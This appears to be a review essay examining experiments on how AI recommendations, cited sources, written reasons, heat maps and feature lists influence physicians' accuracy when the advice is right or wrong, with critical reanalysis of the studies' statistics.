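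Suppose two physicians both correctly diagnose a rash as seborrhoeic dermatitis, and CORA wrongly answers rosacea. One physician is 95% sure of her diagnosis and the other only 55%. Both read the same passage about facial redness in rosacea. The confident physician notices that the passage doesn't rule out her own diagnosis and rates it as unsupportive. The less confident physician already suspects that CORA is right, so she rates the passage as supportive and switches. The study would then show a strong link between perceived support and switching, even if both physicians would have made the same decisions without the passage.

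The researchers tried to prevent this by reminding physicians, above every rating, to judge the passage separately from whether they thought the answer was correct. The reminder may have helped, but physicians' agreement on individual passages was only low to moderate, so the ratings depended on more than the text. Agreement was higher on whether a question had any supportive passage.

Chanda and colleagues published their data, which could provide a partial test. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, so an analyst could use two physicians' ratings to predict whether the third would switch. If physicians gave up right answers more often when *other* physicians found the passages supportive, their own wavering could not fully explain the link. Difficult questions could still produce it, because a tempting wrong answer may both attract physicians and have plausible passages supporting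 it.

The most worrying figure, an RSR of 35%, also comes from few cases. Physicians kept a right answer in eight of the 23 cases in which they saw support for wrong advice. If they had done so in three more, RSR would have been 48%. The 95% interval is 17.2% to 52.6%, compared with 79.2% to 100% for cases without support. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the difference, but its size is very uncertain.

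Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they account for each physician making several decisions but not for several physicians answering the same question. The published percentages imply that CORA answered 24 of the 192 questions with three raters incorrectly. Those 24 questions account for 72 of the 92 decisions involving wrong advice, so a few especially misleading passages could have strongly influenced the result.

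The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without sources. Chanda and colleagues therefore could not test their suggestion that an on-topic citation that doesn't establish the claim may be more dangerous than no citation. The sources may have made physicians more resistant to wrong advice overall, because in half of the wrong cases physicians looked for support and found none. Physicians kept 64.6% of their right answers against wrong advice. The sources weakened their resistance only if they would have kept more than that after seeing CORA's answer alone. Similarly, the sources helped physicians accept right advice only if they would have adopted less than 64.3% of it without sources.

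A comparison group using an assistant without citations would have been practical, because the advice on these questions could have been almost as good. In the benchmark tests, access to the guidelines and textbook raised Llama 4's accuracy by only 1.4 points, and GPT-5's from 92.7% to 93.0%. On the new case reports, however, retrieval clearly improved the advice, adding 10.9 points for Llama 4 and 3.4 for GPT-5.

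Other features of the study make it hard to say what would happen in a clinic. The researchers used only the 45.5% of the original questions for which the search system classified the evidence it found as sufficient. They also hid the names of the guidelines and textbook so that physicians would judge the text and not the source's reputation. A physician using a commercial product can see that a passage comes from a major journal or her own specialty society. The name might persuade her to accept a weak passage, or it might help her notice that a guideline is old or from another country.

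Finally, the study required every physician to rate every passage. In ordinary use, many physicians would not open the references, and the study doesn't show how a reference list affects them. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that the list could raise these physicians' trust too, but those results come from members of the public and cover only self-reported trust.

### When a source supports a wrong answer

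A source can support a wrong answer if the source itself is wrong or out of date. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024), a paper on training models to cite better, warns that even accurate citations can therefore create a false sense of trust. Chanda and colleagues, however, write that when CORA was incorrect, "no cited source could have truly supported it", which would mean that any physician who saw support for a wrong answer had misjudged the source.

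A passage can also support an answer that is marked wrong, because multiple-choice questions ask for the best answer and several options may be reasonable. Suppose a question asks for the best first treatment for a patient with rosacea. The answer key lists metronidazole cream, but CORA chooses doxycycline tablets and cites a passage saying that doxycycline reduces the spots of rosacea. The passage supports doxycycline as a treatment but gives no reason to prefer it to the cream. A physician who had to choose between "Supports" and "Does not support" could defend either rating.

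The answer key can also be wrong. CORA's questions came from existing exam collections, and its passages came from guidelines and a textbook. If a guideline had changed since someone wrote the question, CORA could give the current answer and still be marked wrong. A physician who followed the guideline would then count as misled. Nobody knows how many of the 23 cases were like this, if any, but two or three would make a noticeable difference.

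The study doesn't show whether physicians mistook relevant passages for supporting ones or the passages really did support the wrong answers, because no independent expert judged what the passages established. The remedy depends on which happened. In the first case, physicians could avoid the error by reading more carefully, or the software could point out what was missing. In the second, careful reading would only have made physicians more confident in the wrong answers, and they would have needed a second source or their own knowledge of the field. Chanda and colleagues seem undecided. They write that the failure was not in physicians' judgment of the citations, but also that physicians could not reliably tell on-topic sources from ones that proved the answer.

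### An experiment to separate the explanations

Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary the correctness of the recommendation and the quality of the citations separately. Physicians would see right and wrong recommendations at random, each with a source that supports it, a source that only matches its topic, a source that contradicts it, or no source. The supporting source for a wrong recommendation could be, for example, a withdrawn guideline or a trial in different patients.

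The important comparison would be between wrong answers with a source and the same wrong answers without one. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| How sources affect physicians | Switching to a wrong answer with an on-topic source | Switching to a wrong answer with a contradicting source |
|---|---|---|
| Any source reassures them | More | More |
| They read sources but mistake relevance for support | More | Less |
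| They read sources and judge them accurately | No more | Less |
| They rate sources generously when already wavering, but sources don't affect their decisions | Same | Same |

The researchers should ask physicians how confident they are before showing any advice, so they could check whether sources mainly sway people who were already unsure. They should ask only some of the physicians to rate the sources, because having to rate a passage makes people read it. With the rest, they could see what happens when opening a source is optional. They could measure the effect of prestige by showing the names of the guidelines and journals to only half of the physicians.

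RSR is measured only on cases in which the physician is right at first and the advice is wrong, and the experiment would need many more of these than CORA provided. To detect a fall in RSR from, for example, 80% with no source to 65% with an on-topic source, a standard calculation gives about 138 such cases per group, for 80% power at the 5% significance level. Only 48 of CORA's 736 decisions qualified. At that rate, each group would need about 2,100 decisions, or 132 physicians answering 16 questions each. The number would be higher still because the same physicians and questions would recur across decisions.

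With more planted errors, the study would need far fewer physicians. If half of the recommendations were wrong, and physicians started with the right answer on 71% of those questions, about 25 physicians per group would be enough by the same calculation. But physicians who keep seeing bad advice may start to distrust all the advice, and the experiment would then underestimate how easily a well-cited mistake persuades a physician whose software is usually right.

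## How written reasons affect physicians when the advice is right and when it is wrong

A physician who finds no false premise in a written reason still has to decide how much a good argument should raise her confidence.

### Why a good argument may carry no information

How well a colleague argues for a diagnosis is usually a clue to whether it is right, because people who are unsure tend to hesitate or hedge. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, argue that language models remove this clue by writing equally fluent arguments for right and wrong answers. For example, a model can write that a raised ST segment on a heart tracing indicates a heart attack, and this sounds just as authoritative if the patient instead has pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart that can mimic one.

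Doctors seem to treat an argument as evidence. In *Deciphering Diagnoses* (2023), each of three doctors agreed with proposed diagnoses more often when a generated explanation came with them.

Khanna and colleagues use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, to work out how much an AI's recommendation should change a physician's belief. Suppose a physician must choose one of five drugs, only one of which is right. The AI recommends a given drug with probability μ, its accuracy, if that drug is right, and with probability (1 − μ)/4 if it is wrong, assuming the AI's errors are spread evenly across the four wrong drugs. A recommendation should therefore multiply the physician's odds on the recommended drug by 4μ/(1 − μ), which is about 11 for an AI that is right 73% of the time.

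If the AI argues equally well for right and wrong answers, the written reason should not change the odds any further. In the model, however, readers multiply them again by a *persuasiveness weight*, exp(λq):

odds after = odds before × 4μ/(1 − μ) × exp(λq)

Here *q* is how good the argument seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily arguments sway the reader. The weight is never below 1, so a reason can only push the reader towards the recommendation. The average effect is the same whether the recommendation is right or wrong.

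For example, suppose a student puts 60% on the right drug and 10% on each of the others, and the AI recommends one of the wrong ones. The recommendation alone should cut her probability for the right drug to 30%. If the AI's argument then doubles the odds she gives the recommended drug, it falls to 20%.

The model assumes that the reasons given for wrong answers are as persuasive as those given for right ones, but Khanna and colleagues did not measure their persuasiveness. The model also doesn't account for physicians checking the reasons. A physician who caught a false premise would lower the odds on the recommended drug, which the formula doesn't allow.

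### An experiment with medical students

Khanna and colleagues tested these ideas on 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students in Wuhan, China. Each student answered 15 exam questions by choosing which of five drugs to prescribe, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The advice came from GPT-4o, which was right on 73.4% of the questions in the test bank. The students knew only that its accuracy was above 70%.

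For each question, students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, saw the advice and divided the points again. The payment rule rewarded them for stating their honest probabilities. A randomly chosen half of the students also saw reasons for the advice. One question described a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack and very high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. GPT-4o recommended atorvastatin over fenofibrate, citing both his heart disease and his triglycerides. It could just as easily have used the triglycerides to argue for fenofibrate.

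The table shows the average probability that students finally gave to the right drug.

| AI advice | Decisions | Without reasons | With reasons | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2,827 | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| Wrong | 1,028 | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

The reasons added 6.3 points when the AI's advice was right, which was 73.4% of the time, and subtracted 4.9 points when it was wrong. By the net-effect formula, they added about 3.3 points overall (0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9). They would have no net effect if the AI were right about 44% of the time (4.9/11.2). The harm is less certain than the benefit. In an analysis that allowed for differences between students, the estimated harm was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 8.6.

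The average combines very different results for students who started with the right drug and those who didn't. The next table compares the experiment with an invented example in which every student puts 60% on her first choice and 10% on each other drug, and the reasons double the odds on the AI's choice. Each cell gives the final probability students put on the right drug, first without reasons and then with them.

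| Student's first choice | AI advice | Invented example | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 94% → 97% | 96.2% → 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 30% → 20% | 35.7% → 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 55% → 71% | 74.6% → 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5% → 3% | 4.9% → 3.6% |

The resemblance shows that a single constant push can produce the whole pattern, but it doesn't test the model, because the doubling is an arbitrary choice. Students who were already right had almost nothing to gain from seeing reasons and a lot to lose. For them, reasons would do more good than harm only if the AI were right more than about 96% of the time, compared with about 9% for students who were wrong at first. Neither the student nor the software can determine in advance which group she is in.

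Khanna and colleagues also report that reasons moved students further towards wrong recommendations (7.7 points) than towards right ones (2.3 points), and conclude that reasons impaired students' ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. But the same difference would appear if reasons were equally persuasive in both cases, because students had often already chosen the right drug and had little room to move further towards it.

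Written reasons also made students more certain. On a scale from 0.2 (equal probabilities for all five drugs) to 1 (complete certainty), their average certainty rose from 0.890 to 0.922 when the AI was right and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong. Because it rose more when the AI was wrong, a student's doubt became a slightly weaker sign of an error.

The participants were students choosing drugs in exam questions, although the paper calls them physicians. Khanna and colleagues expect busy practitioners to be even easier to persuade. But practitioners also know more, which could make them harder to persuade.

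In another trial with students, however, Teng and colleagues found that misleading reasons lowered accuracy among 111 medical students and correct ones did not raise it. If that held generally, reasons would lower accuracy with any AI that sometimes gave misleading ones. Correct reasons may not have helped because Teng's students had little left to gain from them, like the Wuhan students who had already chosen the right drug.

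### Showing the AI's uncertainty

Half of the students in Wuhan saw a single recommendation, and the other half saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. When the AI was wrong, adding reasons to the probabilities lowered the average probability students put on the right drug from 18.2% to 11.6%. Adding reasons to a single recommendation lowered it less, from 10.4% to 7.3%. The researchers had expected the probabilities to make students more careful.

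Khanna and colleagues conclude that reasons turn the AI's stated doubt into false certainty. However, the difference between the two reductions could be due to chance, given their standard errors (2.4 and 2.1 points). When the advice was wrong, students who saw both probabilities and reasons also did better than students who saw a single recommendation with reasons. This may just be because they saw the AI's second choice, which is sometimes the right drug.

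Students who saw a single recommendation with reasons did worst when the AI was wrong, but they had the highest overall accuracy, at 72.1%, because the AI was usually right. Average accuracy was 70.4% for students who saw probabilities with reasons and about 68% for each of the two groups that saw no reasons.

### Competence and selective explanation

Khanna and colleagues split the students at the median accuracy of their first answers, and again at their median confidence. Written reasons helped confident but less accurate students most. These students gained 14.9 points when the AI was right and lost 3.7 when it was wrong, for a net gain of 9.9. More accurate students who lacked confidence gained 3.6 points and lost 12.4, for a net loss of 0.7.

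Adding reasons to wrong advice lowered the percentage that the most accurate quarter of students put on the right drug by 10.0 points, compared with 2.6 points for the least accurate quarter. They differed partly because the better students had more to lose. When wrong advice came without reasons, the most accurate quarter put 25.5% on the right drug, while the least accurate quarter put 9.2%. The analysis was exploratory, and chance could explain the difference in harm between more and less accurate students.

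Khanna and colleagues propose showing reasons selectively, either only when the AI's stated confidence is above 85% or only to less accurate users. They estimate gains of 4.4 and 4.7 points in the decisions where reasons appear under these rules, compared with 3.3 points from showing reasons to everyone. Because either rule would show reasons in only about half of all decisions, the average gain across all decisions would be a little over two points, less than from showing reasons every time.

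Another weakness of the confidence rule is that GPT-4o's confidence barely predicted whether it was right. It was right in 74.4% of the cases where its confidence passed the threshold and in 73.4% of all cases. Withholding reasons from accurate but unsure students would avoid only a small net loss, and a hospital would first have to identify those students.

The paper also estimates that selective explanation is worth $2.59 billion a year and universal explanation $1.82 billion, assuming 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error. These figures are not evidence for either policy, because the paper's own formula gives amounts about a hundred times larger. The calculation also counts gains from the selective rules in every diagnosis, including those where no reasons would appear.

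### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Radiologists in the United States did best when they saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a differential diagnosis (five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification) or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

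| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 25.0–30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% | +2.5 points | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

In the last column's ranges, the lower figure is for wrong diagnoses with correct explanations and the higher figure is for wrong diagnoses with incorrect explanations. Only the improvement with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning also outperformed the single diagnosis by 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2).

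Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. Their results support this only in comparison with a differential diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave a single diagnosis.

The 7.2-point advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a single diagnosis came entirely from the cases GPT-4 got right. Based on the published percentages, radiologists followed about 92% of correct diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 89% with a single diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step. Together, these differences meant that radiologists followed a correct diagnosis in about 74% of all cases with step-by-step reasoning and 67% with a single diagnosis.

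Two further analyses tried to remove the effect of differences in GPT-4's accuracy between formats. A regression that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists with AI got roughly 90% or more of these cases right, so few can have involved wrong advice. Even in the full study, GPT-4's step-by-step answers were wrong in only four cases, too few to show reliably how physicians respond to flawed reasoning.

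The poor result for the differential diagnosis is surprising because the format is familiar in medicine. In one case, a woman had a mass behind an eye that had been blind for years, and further masses in her liver. She had melanoma of the eye, but GPT-4's five suggestions started with metastatic carcinoma and did not include melanoma. A differential is meant to keep physicians from settling on one answer too early, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

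### Skin disease, physicians and the public

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared AI predictions with and without written reasons among physicians and the public. Nature Medicine published a later version in August 2026. In both experiments, an image classifier made the diagnosis, and a version of GPT-4 that can read images wrote a reason for it. The comparison group saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence.

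In the first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The classifier was right in 10 of every 12 cases. When it was right, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points, and the prediction with written reasons raised it by 13.4. When it was wrong, the prediction alone lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, and the prediction with written reasons lowered it by 21.1. By the break-even formula, adding reasons would help this group on average if the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time.

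In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. The written reason described the mole's uneven shape, colour and border as signs of melanoma. Such moles can be uneven, so a reader could confirm the description from the photograph and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

The second experiment tested 153 primary care physicians on 12 photographs each, with a wider range of skin diseases and no list of options. The prediction alone raised the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis by 25.8 points, and written reasons raised it by 17.7. Chance could easily explain the 8.1-point difference (p = 0.268), and the interval runs from a 20.7-point disadvantage for written reasons to a 4.4-point advantage. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports for MIT News that clinicians performed best with only the prediction,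 which is true of this sample but may not hold more generally.

Xu and colleagues also found that wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, with or without reasons. They attribute this to the physicians' expertise, but the result doesn't show that physicians recognised the errors. Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and a physician who would have missed the diagnosis anyway can't become less accurate by following bad advice.

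The study's measure of deference has the same problem. Xu and colleagues call a participant "deferential" if all her correct answers came in cases where the AI was right. If the AI is wrong in two cases, a physician who ignores it and has an 11.5% chance of solving each case has about a 78% chance of missing both. Most physicians could therefore count as deferential even if they ignored the AI.

Still, by the same measure, deference was about seven points higher among 320 medical students who did the same task. This is only weak evidence that experience protects people from wrong advice, because the students may also have solved fewer cases alone. The share of deferential physicians was 19 points higher when physicians saw the AI's answer and written reasons before giving their own answer. Each of the eight groups had about 19 physicians, so that difference amounts to only three or four people.

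Written reasons had one clear benefit for physicians. Their confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI, with a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.08. A physician who knows when she is likely to be wrong can ask a colleague or order a test, even if the reasons didn't improve her diagnosis. But the Wuhan students became more certain when they read reasons for wrong answers.

### Why the results differ

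The studies disagree partly because their comparison groups differed. Khanna and colleagues varied whether students saw reasons but drew the recommendations from the same set, so their result comes closest to the effect of reasons alone. Xu and colleagues also kept the predictions the same, but their comparison group saw a confidence score. The large gain in the radiology trial, 12.2 points, was measured against radiologists who had no AI. The trial also compared step-by-step reasoning with a "single diagnosis", but the single diagnosis included some reasons too (it averaged 63 words, compared with 189), so this was a comparison of long and short reasons. GPT-4's diagnoses also differed between the two formats.

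The AI's error rate explains less of why radiologists did best with long reasons and primary care physicians did best with none. It affects the average in every study, but the advice was right in roughly 73% to 83% of cases for the students, the public, the primary care physicians and the radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning, and that range is too narrow to account for the difference.

Another possible explanation is that some reasons make errors easier to see. If a wrong diagnosis follows from a mistake in the reasoning, showing each step should help a physician find that mistake. GPT-4's step-by-step output never combined a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation, while the other two formats sometimes did. In the skin study, GPT-4 had to justify a diagnosis that another program had already made, so its reasons could not show where that program had gone wrong. But the published example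 of step-by-step output also starts with the diagnosis and then lists findings that support it. It reads like a longer defence of an answer, which may be why radiologists caught no more errors with step-by-step output than with a single diagnosis.

Expertise could make physicians either less or more likely to be misled by an explanation. In an article from his department, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), Xu says that experts can check an explanation against what they know, while for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". However, experts also start with more right answers, which a persuasive argument can make them abandon. Expertise protects a physician only if she knows enough about the particular case to find the flaw. The radiologists were working in their own field and rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses that came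 with step-by-step reasoning. A surgeon with a question about diabetes may be more like the students in Wuhan.

Even an expert may miss a wrong conclusion when the explanation for it is correct. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with different kinds of explanation or none. Explanations improved their performance when the advice and the explanation were both right or both wrong. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was correct, the explanation led them to agree with the AI. For example, a report might accurately describe fluid around the lungs but name the wrong cause. A physician who checks the description against the film will find it accurate and may therefore accept the diagnosis.

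## Heat maps, feature lists and facts about the model

Heat maps and feature lists measure how a model responds to its inputs, whereas a language model can write a fluent reason for almost any answer. A physician who understands what heat maps and feature lists measure could therefore use them to detect when a model reached its answer in the wrong way.

### How software makes a heat map or a feature list

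An image classifier converts the brightness of every pixel in an X-ray into a probability, such as a 70% chance of pneumonia. To make a heat map, the software can calculate how much that probability would change if each pixel were slightly brighter or darker. It then overlays colour on the X-ray where the pixels have the largest effects. SmoothGrad, one version of this method, repeats the calculation on copies of the image with random noise added and averages the results, which makes the map less speckled.

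A feature list does the same for items in a patient's record. SHAP, a popular method, calculates how much each item contributed to the model's estimate. Suppose a model estimates a 10% risk of sepsis for the average patient and a 40% risk for a man with a fever and low blood pressure. Its estimate would be 20% with only the fever and 15% with only the low blood pressure. If the software adds the fever first, the fever contributes 10 percentage points and the blood pressure 20. In the opposite order, the blood pressure contributes 5 and the fever 25. SHAP averages the two orders, so the list shows 17.5 points for the fever and 12.5 for the blood pressure.

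These contributions add up to the full 30-point rise. They would be the same if the man had no sepsis, his fever came from flu and his low blood pressure came from his tablets, because the list accounts for the model's estimate whether or not that estimate is right.

Heat maps have the same limitation, so a physician learns most from one when the bright area is somewhere that can't matter.

### When the heat map reveals the error

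Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians notice such obvious faults. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause for each patient.

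The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted the bones, whose density is a clue to age, instead of the lungs. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Clinicians in both groups read two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one.

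| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, prediction alone | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction alone | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

Clinicians who realised that the model's prediction was based on bones should have ignored it, and their accuracy would then have returned to about 73%. The heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy, and even that could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the maps to be obviously faulty and was surprised that they made so little difference. The biased predictions mostly led clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients didn't have.

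The heat maps also did not appear to make bad advice more persuasive. Accuracy was slightly higher with the maps for both models, so clinicians may have paid little attention to them. They may also have misunderstood the maps, since someone who doesn't know what a heat map measures could take bright bones to mean that the AI had found something wrong there. The participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34, and radiologists might have understood the maps better.

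Specialists don't necessarily gain much from heat maps either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it could also have come from looking at the scan a third time, because the map was always shown last.

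*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) gave 28 clinicians more information with each set of ten breast images. The AI first gave only a diagnosis, then added probabilities, the tumour's location and finally its confidence about the location. More information did not always improve accuracy or trust. The fixed order again makes it hard to separate the effects of the displays from those of practice or fatigue.

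*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a 2025 study, offers one hint that explanations can work as developers hope, by making people more confident when the AI is right and less confident when it is wrong. Participants identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, their confidence fell by 0.154 on the study's scale if they saw an explanation and by 0.056 if they didn't. When it was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with an explanation and by 0.296 without one. The researchers caution that the margins of error were large and that a bigger study would have to confirm the difference.

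### A box on the film or a similar case

In 2022, Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared two ways of explaining a diagnosis. They asked 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictional AI assistant. The cases came from the earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, and again six recommendations were right and two were wrong. Some physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw the X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested disease. Radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation by hand.

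| AI advice | Accuracy with a box | Accuracy with a similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

The box clearly worked better when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the box did slightly worse, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). If both differences are taken as measured, the break-even formula shows that the box is better overall whenever the AI is right more than 25% of the time. All the physicians saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation is better than none.

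A box may help mainly by showing physicians where to look. Among films with correct advice, the gap between a box and a similar case was largest for a rib fracture, which is easy to overlook. Physicians found it 64% of the time with a box and 46% with a similar case. Physicians can often see a fracture for themselves once it is pointed out, so the box makes the answer easy to verify, as Fok and Weld recommend.

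But easier checking doesn't fully explain the results. Physicians shown a box spent about four seconds less on the advice and agreed with it faster, even when it was wrong. If they had used the box to check, they should have disagreed faster with wrong advice. Prinster and colleagues call this faster agreement "simple trust", meaning that physicians rely on the advice without verifying it. In one case, the AI diagnosed pneumonia on a normal film. Of the 28 physicians shown a box, only 6 correctly called the film normal, and they spent an average of 16 seconds on the advice. Of the 28 shown a similar case instead, 11 called it normal, and they spent an average of 30 seconds. These numbers are too small to prove that the box misled anyone, but they illustrate the danger of accepting advice without checking it.

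The physicians gave no sign of noticing this, as neither their confidence in their diagnoses nor their ratings of the advice's usefulness differed significantly between the two displays.

### Feature lists and treatment decisions

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors each read 16 written cases of sepsis and prescribed a rate of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with a list of influential patient features. The table shows how far prescriptions moved from those written for the same patients without advice.

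| Information shown | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with feature list | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's recommendation changed prescriptions, but adding the feature list made no noticeable difference. Nobody knows the best dose for these patients, so the study can't show whether the changes would have helped them. Doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and those who rated them higher did not follow the AI's doses more closely. The same group's later eye-tracking study also found that ratings of explanations predicted behaviour poorly.

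Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the list may have been too basic to persuade anyone, or that the doctors had already changed their decisions as much as they were willing to after seeing the recommendation alone. Some doctors also complained that the listed features made no physiological sense. This is a hard problem for designers, since an AI may be valuable because it finds patterns that doctors don't know about. A doctor who rejects every implausible explanation will catch some faulty models but also reject some real discoveries.

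The paper also reviews an experiment outside medicine in which people moved further towards advice that came with an explanation, but the explanation's quality made no difference. In another experiment it reviews, clinicians chose psychiatric drugs with a decision-support tool, and explanations did not protect them from deliberately poor recommendations.

Clinicians may also use an explanation without simply accepting or rejecting the recommendation. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating real past cases of sepsis with the AI Clinician. This model sorts patients into 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor for each state, based on how earlier patients fared. The researchers found four patterns of behaviour:

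- *Ignore:* the recommendation affected none of the clinician's decisions.
- *Negotiate:* the clinician followed some parts of a recommendation and adjusted others.
- *Consider:* the clinician either accepted or overrode each recommendation as a whole.
- *Rely:* the clinician accepted at least part of every recommendation.

A clinician who negotiates might start the vasopressor that the AI suggests but wait an hour before giving more fluid. Explanations made clinicians more confident in their own decisions and led them to rate the AI as more useful, but did not appear to change how often they agreed with its recommendations.

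The 2023 study couldn't show whether negotiating led to better treatment. The newer sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, in which physicians adapted poor recommendations, suggests that it can. The researchers also tested less prescriptive advice, designed to leave more of the reasoning to the physician. In these cases, physicians who received it chose an optimal treatment in only 42.9% of decisions, compared with 56.3% for those given a simple recommendation.

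Which information helps may depend on whether the physician is still open to alternatives. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 study of sepsis treatment, found that a consensus among other clinicians led many participants to doubt their first choice. Once they were open to alternatives, alerts about unusual features of the patient helped them revise their assessment. The researchers still want to test quantitatively whether these cues improve decisions.

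Newer systems let clinicians explore the features behind a prediction. AICare uses a patient's records over time to predict the risk of serious complications. It shows how the risk has changed, an interactive list of the most influential features, and a recommendation written by a language model. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare with 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, who worked both with and without it. With AICare, their confidence rose (p = 0.018) and their mental workload fell (p = 0.023), but their accuracy stayed about the same.

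Senior clinicians explored the data more actively and used it to challenge the AI's reasoning, while junior ones used the display to organise their own analysis. Lower workload is a benefit if accuracy doesn't suffer, but higher confidence may not be, because clinicians who feel surer while making just as many mistakes may be slower to ask for help. However, the study had only 16 participants, so it could have missed a moderate rise or fall in accuracy.

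### Whether later studies have changed the picture

The experiments by Jabbour, Prinster and Nagendran all date from 2023 or earlier, though Prinster's was published in 2024. Later reviews have found mixed results. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 53 studies that examined explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38, researchers reported that these displays made the AI easier to interpret and improved diagnostic accuracy. In 22, some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much. At least seven studies reported both benefits and drawbacks.

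A favourable result may be weak evidence that physicians can judge AI advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 study, for example, all the advice was correct. The 2026 review of medical imaging rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. Later studies have used better interfaces and reported more favourable results, but they do not overturn the finding that clinicians can miss an obvious fault in a heat map.

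### Facts about the model

Software can also show physicians information about the model as a whole, such as which patients were in its training data, how accurate it was on new patients, and whether its predictions agree with clinical trials. This information can help a physician decide when to rely on the model, but it can't identify which particular recommendation is wrong.

Suppose a physician judges 75% of her patients correctly, and a model judges 90% of patients without kidney disease correctly but only 60% of those with it. If 20 of her next 100 patients have kidney disease, she would make 84 correct decisions (72 + 12) by always following the model. If she knew about the weakness and relied on her own judgment for those 20, she would make 87 (72 + 15).

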